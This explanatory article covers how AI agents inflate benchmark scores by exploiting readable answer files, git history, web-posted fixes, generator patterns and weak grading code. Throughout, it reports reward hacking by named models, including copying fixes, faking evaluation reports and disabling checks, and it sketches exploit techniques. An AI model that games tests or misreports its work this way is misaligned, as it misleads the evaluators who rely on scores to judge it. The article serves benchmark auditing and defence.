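# How AI agents exploit evaluation files and task-generator patterns to score highly on benchmarks

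## How an agent benchmark makes tasks and scores them

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks and a procedure for scoring each attempt. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, a file editor and sometimes a web browser. It uses these tools over many turns before submitting a result. Developers use the scores to compare models, and outside evaluators use them to judge what a model could do in real work.

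Many benchmarks produce their tasks with a program called a task generator. Each task, called an instance, has its own inputs and correct answer. Generating tasks takes little effort and makes automatic marking easy, because the program that creates a problem can also save its solution. *VeriWorld* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, builds 3D environments such as mazes from whole numbers and uses a fixed Python program to decide whether the agent has succeeded. *LEGION* (2026) simulates a company's computer records, which contain hundreds of thousands of events, only a tiny fraction of them relevant to the agent's investigation.

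The answer exists as data before the agent starts, and the task carries traces of the program that made it. An agent that finds the answer, or works out enough about the program to infer it, can score highly without the skill the designer wanted to measure. Researchers count this as reward hacking, which means raising the score by bypassing what the designer meant the task to require.

### One log, from seed to score

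An invented task shows where agents can exploit a benchmark. It resembles the log-forensics tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a suite that measures how often agents take shortcuts. The agent receives a server log of 200,000 lines and must list the IDs of the twelve requests that failed because of one faulty database connection. Searching for the word "error" wouldn't isolate them, because several hundred other requests failed for ordinary reasons. The honest solution is to trace each failed request back to the connection it used.

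The generator takes a few parameters (the number of lines, planted faults and decoys) and a seed, such as 4172. A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom number generator and determines its output, so the same seed and parameters always produce the same log. Designers value this because outsiders can rebuild the test without asking its makers. The security benchmark in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), for example, has seeded generators that reproduce its task files byte for byte. But anyone with the generator's code, parameters and seed, including the agent, can also rebuild the answer.

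The generator now writes ordinary traffic, inserts the twelve faulty records, and saves two files, `server.log` and `expected.json`, the second of which contains the twelve IDs. The way it inserts the records can make them easy to identify. For example, if the routine for ordinary traffic writes times to the millisecond and the routine for faults writes them to the microsecond, a search for long timestamps returns exactly the twelve records, and the agent never has to look at a database connection. This is a generator regularity, a predictable feature of how the program makes instances that lets the agent infer a hidden property.

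The harness is the software that sets up the environment, runs the agent and calls the grader. It should put the log and the instructions into the agent's workspace and keep `expected.json` out. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) includes this split in its definition of a task, with the workspace and instruction visible to the agent and the solution plan and checking programs hidden. In practice, the visible and hidden files are often stored together at first. The *Overview* page for Harbor, a widely used framework for running such tests, describes a task as one directory with an instruction file and separate folders for the environment, the reference solution and the tests. According to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, task authors using the older Terminal-Bench format sometimes copied the tests folder into the agent's environment by accident.

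A task can also leak information in less obvious ways than through an answer file. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) bars gold labels, scoring rubrics, evaluator scripts and checksums from the prompt. Checksums are short codes that programs compute from data to verify it. If the log task came with a checksum for each correct ID, the agent could compute one for every ID in the log and keep the twelve that match. A folder called `seed4172_faults12` would reveal the seed and the number of faults before the agent had opened anything.

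While the agent works, the environment can give it information about the answers. If a checking command returns "9 of 12 correct", the agent can swap IDs in and out until the count reaches twelve. If the container has network access and the benchmark's repository is public, the agent may be able to read the repository. Earlier attempts can also leave material behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the git history (the stored record of file changes) from previous trials.

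Finally, the grader compares the submission with the hidden answer. Thaman's grader runs outside the agent's sandbox, recomputes the expected output, and reads submissions from one folder. If a grader shares the agent's container, the agent may be able to read the grader's code and data during the run. In May, Harbor (2026) added an option to grade in a separate sandbox that receives only the files listed in the task.

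### Why a shell changes what is visible

When a model answers a written question, the designer can read the prompt and know everything the model could see of that test item. Reading the prompt is not enough with an agent, because the agent decides what to look at. It can list directories, read file dates and environment variables, inspect the version history, and try commands whose error messages mention paths. *Background*, a page on evaluation cheating from the US standards institute NIST, attributes many unintended solutions to code execution because it gives an agent such a flexible way to interact with its environment.

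An agent's ability to run code matters as much as its access to the files. A person or a model reading excerpts of the log would probably miss twelve lines with microsecond timestamps among 200,000, but an agent with a shell can tabulate the length of every timestamp in one command. It can also test one guess after another about what else the faulty records share, checking each against the whole file in a few seconds. Agents can therefore exploit regularities that did little harm in a paper test.

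Rereading the instructions is therefore a weak check, and some designers now compare what the agent can observe. In certain tasks of *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the agent gets an ambiguous reply to an operation that may or may not have taken effect. Each task has one version in which the operation took effect and one in which it didn't. The benchmark requires everything the agent can see up to that point to be the same in both versions, including the task introduction, the seed, the tool descriptions and the timing of the reply. Automated tests check that the recorded observations are equal. The log's designer could have caught the timestamps with a similar check that no field except the database connection separates planted faults from decoys.

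### From exposure to a misleading score

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, offer a general way to describe all this, which they developed for an audit of 2,385 recorded runs. They treat a benchmark as a protocol with four parts:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{E, I, S, V\}$$

*E* is the environment, here the container with its shell. *I* is the information flow, which covers everything the agent can observe, whether or not the designer intended it. *S* is the scoring function that assigns credit. *V* is verification, which supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in a way that fits the claim about its ability. For the log task, *S* might compare two lists of IDs, while *V* might be a review of the transcript (the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and observations) to see how the agent arrived at its list. The protocol is valid if an agent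 still needs the intended capability to succeed, which a sound dataset and a sensible metric don't guarantee.

On this account, a benchmark's validity fails in three steps. First, the benchmark has an exposure, meaning that information or control that can affect the score is within the agent's reach. The agent then exploits the exposure to obtain or improve a score. Finally, the score is misleading if it overstates the capability that the benchmark claims to measure.

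Exposures, exploits and misleading scores need to be distinguished because an agent can leave an exposure unused, and a score can mislead without any exploit. One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, asked for a fast hash join, a way of matching records between two tables. The environment stored the expected match count and checksum where the agent's program could have read and returned them. Shao and colleagues recorded only an exposure, because the agent they examined wrote a genuine hash join and never read the values. In a task from another benchmark, WildClawBench, an agent read a book chapter but stopped without writing the required summary. The harness gave the empty submission full marks, although the agent had exploited nothing.

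Evaluators don't all count the same things as faults. Under the scoring guide in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), an answer in the prompt can count as a violation even if the model ignores it, but only runs in which the agent demonstrably used the answer and passed receive the top severity. Counting ignored answers is reasonable for a benchmark designer, since the next agent may use them. A reader who wants to know whether a published score is inflated also needs evidence that the agent used the answer. Using it doesn't necessarily mean the agent broke a rule. NIST's standard is the evaluator's intent, and an ordinary file search can defeat that intent without violating any instruction.

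For the size of the distortion, Shao and colleagues use the "Mislead gap", or score inflation:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

G is the agent's score with the shortcut minus its score on the same task without it. Suppose an agent attempts 50 instances of the log task while `expected.json` is readable and gets 46 right, a score of 0.92. The evaluator then deletes the file, changes nothing else, and reruns the same 50 instances. This time the agent gets 17 right, a score of 0.34, so G = 0.92 − 0.34 = 0.58.

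A stronger agent might also copy from the file on every instance and score 0.92, then solve 45 of the 50 without it. Its G is 0.02, well within the variation between runs. G measures the error in the score and is a poor guide to how often the agent took the shortcut. It also applies only to the tasks compared. If 10 tasks in a benchmark of 500 have the leak and G on those 10 is 0.58, the overall score rises by about 0.012.

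The value of the formula's second term is often unknown. Shao and colleagues accept a value from a rerun after a repair, an experiment that removes the shortcut, or a defensible baseline from elsewhere. Without any of these, an auditor can still show that an agent used an exposure but can't measure the gain.

### Five sources of exposure

Shao and colleagues classify exposures by which part of the protocol they enter through. The right-hand column below shows their scheme applied to the invented log.

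| Source | What comes within reach | In the log task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A public solution, or a task so familiar that its origin gives the answer away | The benchmark's repository is online and the container has network access |
| Hidden state | Withheld files or labels, or settings the agent should have had to infer | `expected.json` is readable; a folder name contains the number of faults |
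| Generation mechanism | Predictable ordering, seeds, shapes or templates | Planted records have longer timestamps |
| Interaction feedback | Responses from the evaluator that narrow down the answer | A checking command replies "9 of 12 correct" |
| Evaluation pipeline | Gaps in the scoring procedure, or control over it | The grader checks only that the twelve IDs are present, so a list of every ID passes |

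Thaman's task of extracting IDs from a log limits how many extra IDs a submission may contain, which closes the gap in the last row.

The sources can overlap. A seed printed in a configuration file is a readable setting, and it also lets the agent exploit the generation mechanism. Shao and colleagues label such runs by the condition most directly connected to the effect on the score. Unlike the other sources, the generation mechanism can leave a giveaway in the data that the agent has to read. If the task is to analyse a log, for example, the log can't be hidden from the agent.

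### Training contamination and grader tampering

Two other problems produce inflated scores and are easy to confuse with this one.

Training contamination happens before the test, when a model's training data include the benchmark's questions and answers. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, call this internal leakage and contrast it with external leakage, in which an agent retrieves the answers from the web while it works. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, makes a similar distinction and notes that leakage during a run can occur even when the benchmark is newer than the model. The remedies differ too. A fresh log from a new seed defeats a model that has memorised the old twelve IDs. It does nothing about the timestamps, because the new log has the same flaw. (A model that learned the generator's source code in training, and applied that knowledge to a new instance, would fall somewhere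 between the two.)

In grader tampering, an agent changes the system that scores its work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software and a test suite checks the result. Without knowing the correct repair, an agent can add a nine-line configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically and that rewrites every test result as a pass. Thaman distinguishes tampering from leakage, in which the agent gets answers or decisive intermediate values from information that is available alongside the task but outside its specification. Write protection prevents much tampering, but it doesn't prevent leakage from an answer file because the agent can still read it.

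Hamin and Edelman divide the field differently in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's 2025 review of its own test logs. They distinguish "solution contamination" from "grader gaming", which includes exploiting a weak test without altering it. In their terms, an agent that reads the visible tests and writes code to fit only those cases is gaming the grader. It is also inferring what the grader rewards from files it can see, which puts it in the same group as the agent that spots the long timestamps.

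That kind of inference requires no memory of the benchmark and doesn't change the grader. It can also produce a correct submission, because an agent that copies twelve IDs from a file, or picks them out by their timestamps, can submit the same IDs as one that traces connections. A grader that checks only the answer cannot distinguish these methods. Thaman therefore scores each run separately for correctness and for whether the agent took a shortcut, using the log of commands and file reads for the second score. A single run can be both correct and exploitative.

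## Answers left in files the agent can read

Running an agent benchmark requires files besides the task itself, such as expected answers, test code, logs and settings. These files are called evaluation artifacts. Tasks also have metadata, which is information about a task that isn't part of its content, such as file names, identifiers and version history. Designers usually expose answers in these places by accident, by putting them where the grader or build script can find them but the agent can read them too.

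### An index beside the log

Thaman describes a run by OpenAI's o3 model on a task much like the invented one with the faulty database connection. The agent gets a 50 MB service log, a time window and some error codes. It must write the matching trace IDs, the labels that tie log lines to individual requests, into `trace_ids.txt`. Solving the task honestly takes about eight tool calls, in which the agent parses the log with Python, keeps the matching entries, removes duplicates and writes the list.

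In this run o3 listed the task directory and found `_meta/trace_index.json`, a file the task instructions don't mention. The file was for the grader's internal use and held the finished list of IDs. o3 copied them into its output in two tool calls.

The submission was correct, so the grader passed it. A separate monitor, which flags any read inside the metadata folder, logged the run as a leakage exploit. With the folder removed, o3 solved the task honestly. It evidently could have passed this task without the shortcut, which only saved it work.

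Most people would start a job like this by listing a directory, and doing so isn't an exploit in itself, but Thaman's rules sometimes flagged it as one. A hand check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, all borderline cases in which the agent listed a directory but didn't use the metadata.

The index was there because the generator has to work out the IDs for grading, and saving them beside the log keeps each instance's files together. Thaman argues that this set-up copies the common practice of putting grading scripts and metadata next to the agent's inputs, and reports adding no extra weaknesses. This is a little hard to reconcile with a suite designed to offer shortcuts and a harness that puts decoys into the standard environment. The run is good evidence of what o3 may do when it can see an index. Across the suite, models took some shortcut in 0% to 13.9% of runs. Finding out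 whether ordinary benchmarks leave such files where agents can read them requires looking at benchmarks that were not built to study cheating.

### Expected outputs in the work image

AutoLab, for example, has a task that asks the agent to train the smallest neural network that can exceed a required accuracy on held-out positions from the game Connect-3. Held-out data are test inputs or answers that the designer withholds from the agent and uses for grading. According to Shao and colleagues, the build script saved the test positions and their labels as `/tests/X_test.npy` and `/tests/y_test.npy` in the work image, the saved file system from which the agent's container starts.

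The grader imports the agent's own `solve.py`, calls its prediction function on the test positions and compares the results with the labels. An agent could submit a network with no parameters and a prediction function that opens `y_test.npy` and returns its contents. This submission would get perfect accuracy and the largest possible reward for compactness. The labels were in the image because the grader needs them when it runs the agent's code. Hiding the reference solution, the precaution a designer is most likely to remember, doesn't prevent this exploit if the agent can still read the labels.

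Shao and colleagues found no evidence that the agent used the labels, so they recorded only an exposure. A firmer conclusion is possible for AutoLab's hash-join task, where the score stands because the agent never read the stored match count and checksum. The build had computed these values in advance with a baseline program and left them under `/tests/` too, for the grader to compare against. The task rewards speed, and returning the stored values would have taken constant time.

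Information that only hints at the answer can be harder to judge. In an AutoLab task on selecting training data, every sample had a label naming its source, and the labels revealed which samples were examples of following instructions. Datasets normally include source labels. Shao and colleagues counted the labels as an exposure but did not claim that they had inflated the score, because their effect on the trained model was unclear. In eight of AutoLab's 36 tasks, the main exposure was that the agent could access withheld files or revealing settings.

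Answers can also be left in memory. KernelBench tests the writing of fast programs for graphics processors. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, a report on an automated audit of 13 other benchmarks, describes a known fault in KernelBench. A standard command that reserves memory without clearing it could return memory that still contained the reference answer. A submission could then present that answer as its own result without computing anything.

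### Configuration files

WebArena tests whether an agent can use websites for tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and managing content. For many tasks, the grader compares the text of the agent's reply with a reference answer. All the reference answers are in plain text in one file, `config_files/test.raw.json`. The first task is to name the best-selling product of 2022, and the answer, "Quest Lumaflex Band", is a few lines below the question in that file.

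Keeping each task's question in the same record as what the grader needs to check the reply is sensible, because the harness has only one file to load. But the file was on the same file system as the agent, with no sandbox between them. Even an agent confined to a browser may be able to read it, since Shao and colleagues note that a browser can open local addresses beginning with `file://`. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* gives an exploit of about a dozen lines that loads the file, looks up the task number and returns the stored answer. The exploit gets a perfect score on every string-matching task without visiting a page.

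An auditing program wrote that exploit, so it isn't evidence that evaluated models do the same. Published scores suggest that they mostly don't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 68.0% on WebArena for the model and 74.3% for the best multi-agent system. Agents that routinely read the file should score much higher. Wang and colleagues, who audited ten benchmarks, still treat "answers shipped with the test" as one of eight recurring flaws. Their definition covers any reference solution the agent can reach while it works, on a local disk or at a public address. They list it as a major flaw of WebArena and of MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering.

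Cybench consists of hacking puzzles in which the agent must recover a secret string, called a flag. CAISI found that one task's configuration file accidentally included the flag, that agents could access the file in the environment, and that they had come across the flag there. A harness needs the flag to check submissions, so a settings file is a natural place to keep it.

### Corrected code and hidden tests in the container

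In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the grader runs tests that the agent isn't supposed to see. To run, those tests need the project, its dependencies and the agent's changes in one place. The task container already has all three, so designers are tempted to keep the tests there too.

Shao and colleagues found a bad case of this in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The task was to fix how Ansible, a tool for administering servers, handles certain connections. A temporary folder in the container held a readable copy of the repository with the corrected code and the hidden tests. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the test file and ran it. It then compared each changed source file in its working directory with the corrected version and confirmed that they matched byte for byte, so its submission was the project's own fix.

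Hidden tests can help an agent even without the corrected code, because they specify what the program should output. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain mentions an agent that obtained the hidden test files for its task and hardcoded the error message they checked for.

### Version history

The most widely documented leak comes from a project's git history. To make a task, a benchmark designer takes a bug that has already been fixed, copies the project's repository and resets it to the version just before the fix. The designer leaves the history in because real repositories include it and programmers often use it to check when and why a line changed.

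Setting a repository back to an earlier version changes the files in the working folder but doesn't delete the later versions, which may run up to the day the designer copied the project. An agent can list them with `git log --all` and print the changes in any one of them with `git show`. Tags and other labels can keep a later version reachable even after the designer has removed the branches.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how this happened at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, a training run of its Laguna M.1 model jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%. That would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, above much bigger ones. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump. In one published transcript, an agent working on Ansible searches the project's full history for the name of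 the function it has to fix. It finds a later commit (a saved set of changes) that makes the fix, lists the files involved and then prints the whole change.

The fault recurs from one benchmark to the next. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) traces it from the original SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) adds Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Adams and colleagues also found it in the build files of SWE-PolyBench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual, where tags could reveal the fix. Each new benchmark is built the same way, by copying a repository and resetting it to an earlier state, so each designer has to know about the problem or rediscover it.

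Leaked answers also matter in training, where a model that finds one earns a reward and learns to look again. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirms that official SWE-bench images had kept the commits with the fixes. MiMo's developers tracked this behavior in a training experiment by counting phrases such as `git log --all` in Qwen3-32B's transcripts. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) also list solutions recoverable from the environment among the reward hacks they had to deal with.

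*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared results on SWE-bench Pro before and after removing future commits from the repository history. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 3.66 points, and GPT-5.4 fell by 3.32 points. Other models' scores barely changed. The differences depend on how the models habitually work, since a model that never looks at the history can't gain from it. When models were told to inspect the history, Qwen3.6 27B scored 17 points higher than it did on the cleaned version, and Qwen3-Coder Next scored 21 points higher. Opus 4.6 lost almost seven points even though it had printed the fixing commit with `git show` in only 4.67% of instances. That count probably misses some of the copying, because other commands can reveal the same change, and variation between runs may also explain part of the gap.

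Copying can also be far more common than its effect on the score suggests. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* reports that researchers then found the model had used `git log` to copy the answer in 24.4% of its runs, and that the corrected score was 76.2%. The score would have dropped to about 57% if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks it copied, so it could apparently solve most of them unaided.

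An agent can see later commits without seeing the fix. In CAISI's logs, Opus 4 looked at future commits in several repositories but never at the accepted solution to its own task. In one run, it searched the history for a number that appears in the relevant tests and found a later commit that changed those tests. Such a commit is a hint about what the grader expects, and an evaluator who searches transcripts only for the finished fix would miss it.

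### Names that lead to a public answer

A container with no answers in it can still contain information that points to one. SWE-bench Pro builds each instance from a public commit and includes that commit's hash, the unique code git uses to refer to it, in the instance's identifier. The hash lets a maintainer trace a task back to its origin, but it also lets anyone else look up the fix.

In the case Shao and colleagues describe, the agent had to add support for importing book records to OpenLibrary, an online catalogue. It downloaded the public repository, searched the history for the commit that had added the feature, and copied exactly the files that made up the solution. It probably did not need the hash in the task's identifier, since a search by topic would have led to the same commit. Removing hashes from identifiers would help only a little if the project's name and a description of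 the bug remain, as they must in a realistic task.

A similar case in AutoLab involved no software history. One task asks the agent to search for the smallest sorting network for 16 inputs, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 16 values in order. The task's metadata mentions a known optimal network with 60 comparisons, and that network is published. The agent wrote it out and got full marks, with no sign of a search in its transcript. A designer can use a known optimum to set the scoring scale, but here it meant the agent could give a well-known answer instead of searching for one.

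The public web seems to be a bigger source of copied fixes than anything in the container. Jain's automated auditor examined 731 runs of Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the model copied the accepted fix or the corrected file almost word for word from the web. In 9%, it took the fix from the bundled history. Sometimes the environment prompted the search. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, but the image had a version of jq newer than the fix. The agent tried and failed to reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already fixed it, and searched for the fix.

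Jain then reran the tests with the history hidden and network access limited to package registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. As with IQuest-Coder, copying was much more common than success that depended on it. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, which accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, although *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* measured a loss of almost seven for the same model from hiding the history alone. The two teams used different harnesses, and Jain warns that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, so any single figure for how much a leak raises a model's score is uncertain.

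Designers leave the network open because agents need it to install software, and some tasks can't work without it. BrowseComp, for example, has 1,266 questions that all require searching the web. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered its published BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6 after a better detection system flagged more of what the company calls "unintended solutions". In a set-up with several cooperating agents, the system flagged 11 cases. Anthropic blocked more sites and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, the system flagged three more cases. Anthropic marked them wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Rerunning the questions is fairer because it gives credit for those the model can answer without the leak.

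### Solution contamination and grader gaming

Hamin and Edelman at NIST use two categories. In solution contamination, the agent exploits leaked information, and in grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring. Information counts as contamination if it would not be available in the situation the benchmark imitates. A programmer can read a project's past commits but not its future ones, so only future commits count as contamination.

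Most of CAISI's examples of contamination involve agents getting answers from the internet. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a Cybench puzzle, searched it for the letters that flags begin with, and submitted the string it found. CAISI confirmed three such solutions by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench screened by human reviewers, o3 twice solved a task by reading a newer release of the software it was supposed to repair. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install what they needed, but o3 could also use it to get the newer release, either from GitHub or through the package installer.

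The examples of grader gaming involve no leaked answer. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes, GPT-4o was meant to craft a request that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data, and the grader accepted this because it tested only whether the server had stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini was meant to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead.

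Contamination and grader gaming were both rare in CAISI's logs. Contamination led to successful solutions in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. Grader gaming led to them in at least 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified logs and 4.8% of the logs for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. These are lower bounds from older logs, and all are lower than the 57% and 9% that Jain found for Opus 4.8. Differences in benchmarks and detection methods may explain some of the gap, but the models also differ, and Jain's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 suggests that this behavior can increase quickly from one version to the next.

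Failed attempts were much more common than successes. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag, and none succeeded. Several models also edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified to change the expected outputs or skip tests they were failing. They gained nothing, because the grader restores those files before it runs them.

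## What scoring code reveals about the tests

An agent that finds no answers in its environment and can't alter the tests may still be able to read the code that will score its work. It can learn from that code what a submission needs in order to pass, which may be much less than the task requires.

Suppose the workspace for the invented log task contains the grading script but no `expected.json`. The script requires all twelve faulty IDs and allows up to three others. It doesn't reveal which IDs are faulty, but an agent that has narrowed the failures down to fifteen candidates can submit all fifteen and pass without working out which three are wrong.

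Scoring code shows which properties of a submission the grader checks and which it ignores. It may also show that inputs repeat, that stored data persists between runs, or how many rounds the grader will play. An agent can also exploit the way the grader treats failed runs. In an example that Thaman reconstructed from recurring patterns, the harness excludes any run longer than 120 seconds from scoring. The agent, faced with 47 failing tests, writes a database connection that keeps retrying for more than 300 seconds, so the run counts as incomplete instead of receiving a low score.

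Reading the tests is often legitimate, since programmers do it to find out what a function should do when the instructions are vague. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) doesn't count read-only inspection of the tests as reward hacking, but it does count opening `test_cases.json` and writing code to return the listed outputs. This distinction works when the submission contains copied answers, but it is harder to apply when the agent has only learned which parts of the work it can skip.

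### A model file that the checker never opens

One of Thaman's tasks requires the agent to build a small machine-learning pipeline that preprocesses the data, selects features, splits the data, trains a model and evaluates it. The agent has to submit the trained model as `model.pkl`, along with a `report.json` file that gives the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct), recall (the share of actual positives that it finds) and F1, which combines the two.

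In the run Thaman describes, the agent, a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read `check_submission.py` and saw that the script looked for three numbers in the report and checked that `model.pkl` existed, but never loaded the model. The agent then created an empty model file and invented three numbers that were plausible for the mix of classes in the data. The submission passed every check. In its reasoning, the agent described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

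Thaman's illustrative version of the run gives the invented values as 0.847 for precision, 0.812 for recall and 0.829 for F1. They are a reconstruction, not a record of what the agent wrote, but they show how little a stricter check of the report would achieve. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.847 \times 0.812}{0.847 + 0.812} \approx 0.829$$

The three numbers agree with one another, so a script that checked the arithmetic would have accepted them too. Rejecting empty model files wouldn't help much either, because the agent could save an untrained model. As long as the agent can read the script, it can find each new check on the form of the submission and fake what that check requires.

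The fix is to validate the full output by running the model. Thaman's final grader recomputes the metrics on data that the agent never sees, which exposed the invented report. Thaman also tested a broader defense that verifies each step of a task by tying its output to its inputs. Used alone, it reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 4.4% across the suite.

Running the agent's model is also risky, because Python can execute code hidden in a `.pkl` file when it loads the file. The agent could use that code to take over the scoring, so the grader needs to load the model in a sandbox. Wang and colleagues list this kind of fault, in which the evaluator executes data that the agent controls, separately from gaps in the scoring logic.

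Scoring gaps are also hard to find with a simple search of the code. Wang and colleagues' auditing tool, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's scoring code and write an exploit that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. Fixed search rules helped it find some faults, such as calls that execute submitted text, but were less useful for logic errors, because a missing check leaves no code to search for. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing the grader with adversarial submissions before release. An obvious one would be an empty model with an invented report.

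### One hundred rounds against the same opponent

*CodeClash* (2025) describes the rules of Core War, a 1984 programming game included in its coding benchmark. Players write small programs, called warriors, in a simple language, Redcode. A simulator loads the warriors into one circular block of memory and runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. A process dies if it reaches an invalid instruction, and a warrior loses when all its processes are dead. If both warriors survive for the maximum number of cycles, the round is a draw.

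In Terminal-Bench's CoreWars task, the agent submits a warrior, which the grader runs against each opponent. In an attempt that Shao and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized that each opponent would play a block of 100 deterministic rounds, and that a part of memory called P-space would persist throughout the block. In pMARS, a simulator for the game, the number of rounds is a command-line option, according to the manual on Ubuntu Manpages. An agent that can see the grading command can therefore learn the length of a match.

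The Corewar Lexicon's *P-Space* describes a private area of memory that only one warrior can access directly and that survives between rounds. Its first location records how the previous round ended, with 0 for a loss, 1 for a win and 2 for a tie. The agent's warrior used P-space to alternate between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, count the wins for each, and play the better one for the remaining rounds in the block. The agent tuned the warrior against the exact command that the grader would run.

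Suppose strategy A always beats the first opponent and always loses to the second, while strategy B does the reverse. A warrior that only plays A wins 100 of its 200 rounds. A warrior that tries each strategy five times against each opponent and then keeps the better one loses five rounds to each, so it wins 190. In a ten-round match, though, the trials would take up the whole match, and the warrior would do no better than one with a single strategy.

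Shao and colleagues consider this score misleading because the task was meant to test the design of one robust warrior. They argue that the agent's warrior wouldn't generalize to a different opponent or to matches without persistent memory. They are right about memory, since the warrior can't choose between its two strategies without a record of earlier rounds. Their claim about opponents is less convincing, because a warrior that learns which strategy works should cope with an unfamiliar opponent better than a warrior with only one of those strategies, provided the match is long enough.

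Core War players also consider this technique normal. The Corewar Lexicon calls choosing a strategy "absolutely the most common use of P-space", and a glossary on the site Core War has an entry for these programs, which players call P-switchers. The agent wrote a working warrior that wins rounds, whereas the agent in the data-pipeline task trained no model. Whether the score is misleading depends largely on whether the designer meant to let warriors adapt. Shao and colleagues don't give a score for the same warrior with its memory reset, so it's unclear how much the score is inflated, if at all.

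They propose randomizing the opponents and seeds and resetting persistent state (P-space) between rounds. This would make the task a cleaner test of a single strategy but remove a normal part of the game. A designer who wants to keep P-space could say in the instructions that warriors may adapt. Separating the grader from the workspace, as Terminal-Bench 3.0 now does, wouldn't resolve the issue, because a player can reasonably expect to know the rules of a match.

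### Warm-up runs on the measured inputs

The first few runs of a program are often slower than later ones because the computer is still loading code and setting up memory. Benchmarks that score speed therefore tend to run a submission several times before timing it. If these warm-up runs use the same inputs as the timed runs, the agent's program can compute the results during warm-up and reuse them when it is timed.

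Shao and colleagues showed this with a case they constructed on MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The agent had to write a fast load-balancing routine for a mixture-of-experts model, a neural network that sends each input to a few of its many specialized parts. The harness ran the routine three times as a warm-up, then timed it on the same inputs.

The agent added a cache that lasted as long as the program stayed loaded. The routine computed and stored its results during the warm-up, then returned them when it received the same inputs during the timed run. The measured time was about 0.009 milliseconds, the time it took to look up an entry in a Python dictionary. The results could be entirely correct, so comparing them with a reference answer wouldn't reveal the problem.

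Programmers often cache results, so a reviewer who saw only the submitted code might consider it good practice. The measured time of 0.009 milliseconds is more suspicious because it is orders of magnitude faster than any real implementation of the routine. But the reviewer can't explain that time without also knowing how the harness chooses its inputs.

Shao and colleagues built this case to test their audit method, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents use such caches. They found no misleading scores in 139 ordinary runs on MLS-Bench, but opportunities to exploit scoring code are easier to find. In AutoLab, faults in the scoring pipeline were the main vulnerability in 11 of 36 tasks, more than any other source. In one of those tasks, the agent must write a fast program to sort 50 million integers. The harness generates the integers from a fixed seed and copies the same array into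 each of five timed trials. A program could sort the array once and return the stored result in the other four trials, but the agent in the audited run wrote a genuine sorting algorithm.

Shao and colleagues suggest repairing the load-balancing task by using different inputs for the warm-up and the measurement, or by clearing global state between them. Changing the inputs is probably safer, because clearing the program's variables would miss a cache saved to disk. The new inputs also have to be secret, since an agent that could predict them could compute the results in advance. For the sorting task, the recommended repair is a new secret input for every timed trial, a reset of persistent state, and a check of the complete output. Some inputs take longer to process than others, so a designer who changes them between trials may need more trials to get a stable time.

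### Visible scoring code and the rate of cheating

The best-known evidence that visible scoring code encourages cheating comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2025 it tested o3 on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in about 30% of runs. METR suggests this is because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made the function easier to bypass and may also have primed the model to think about bypassing it.

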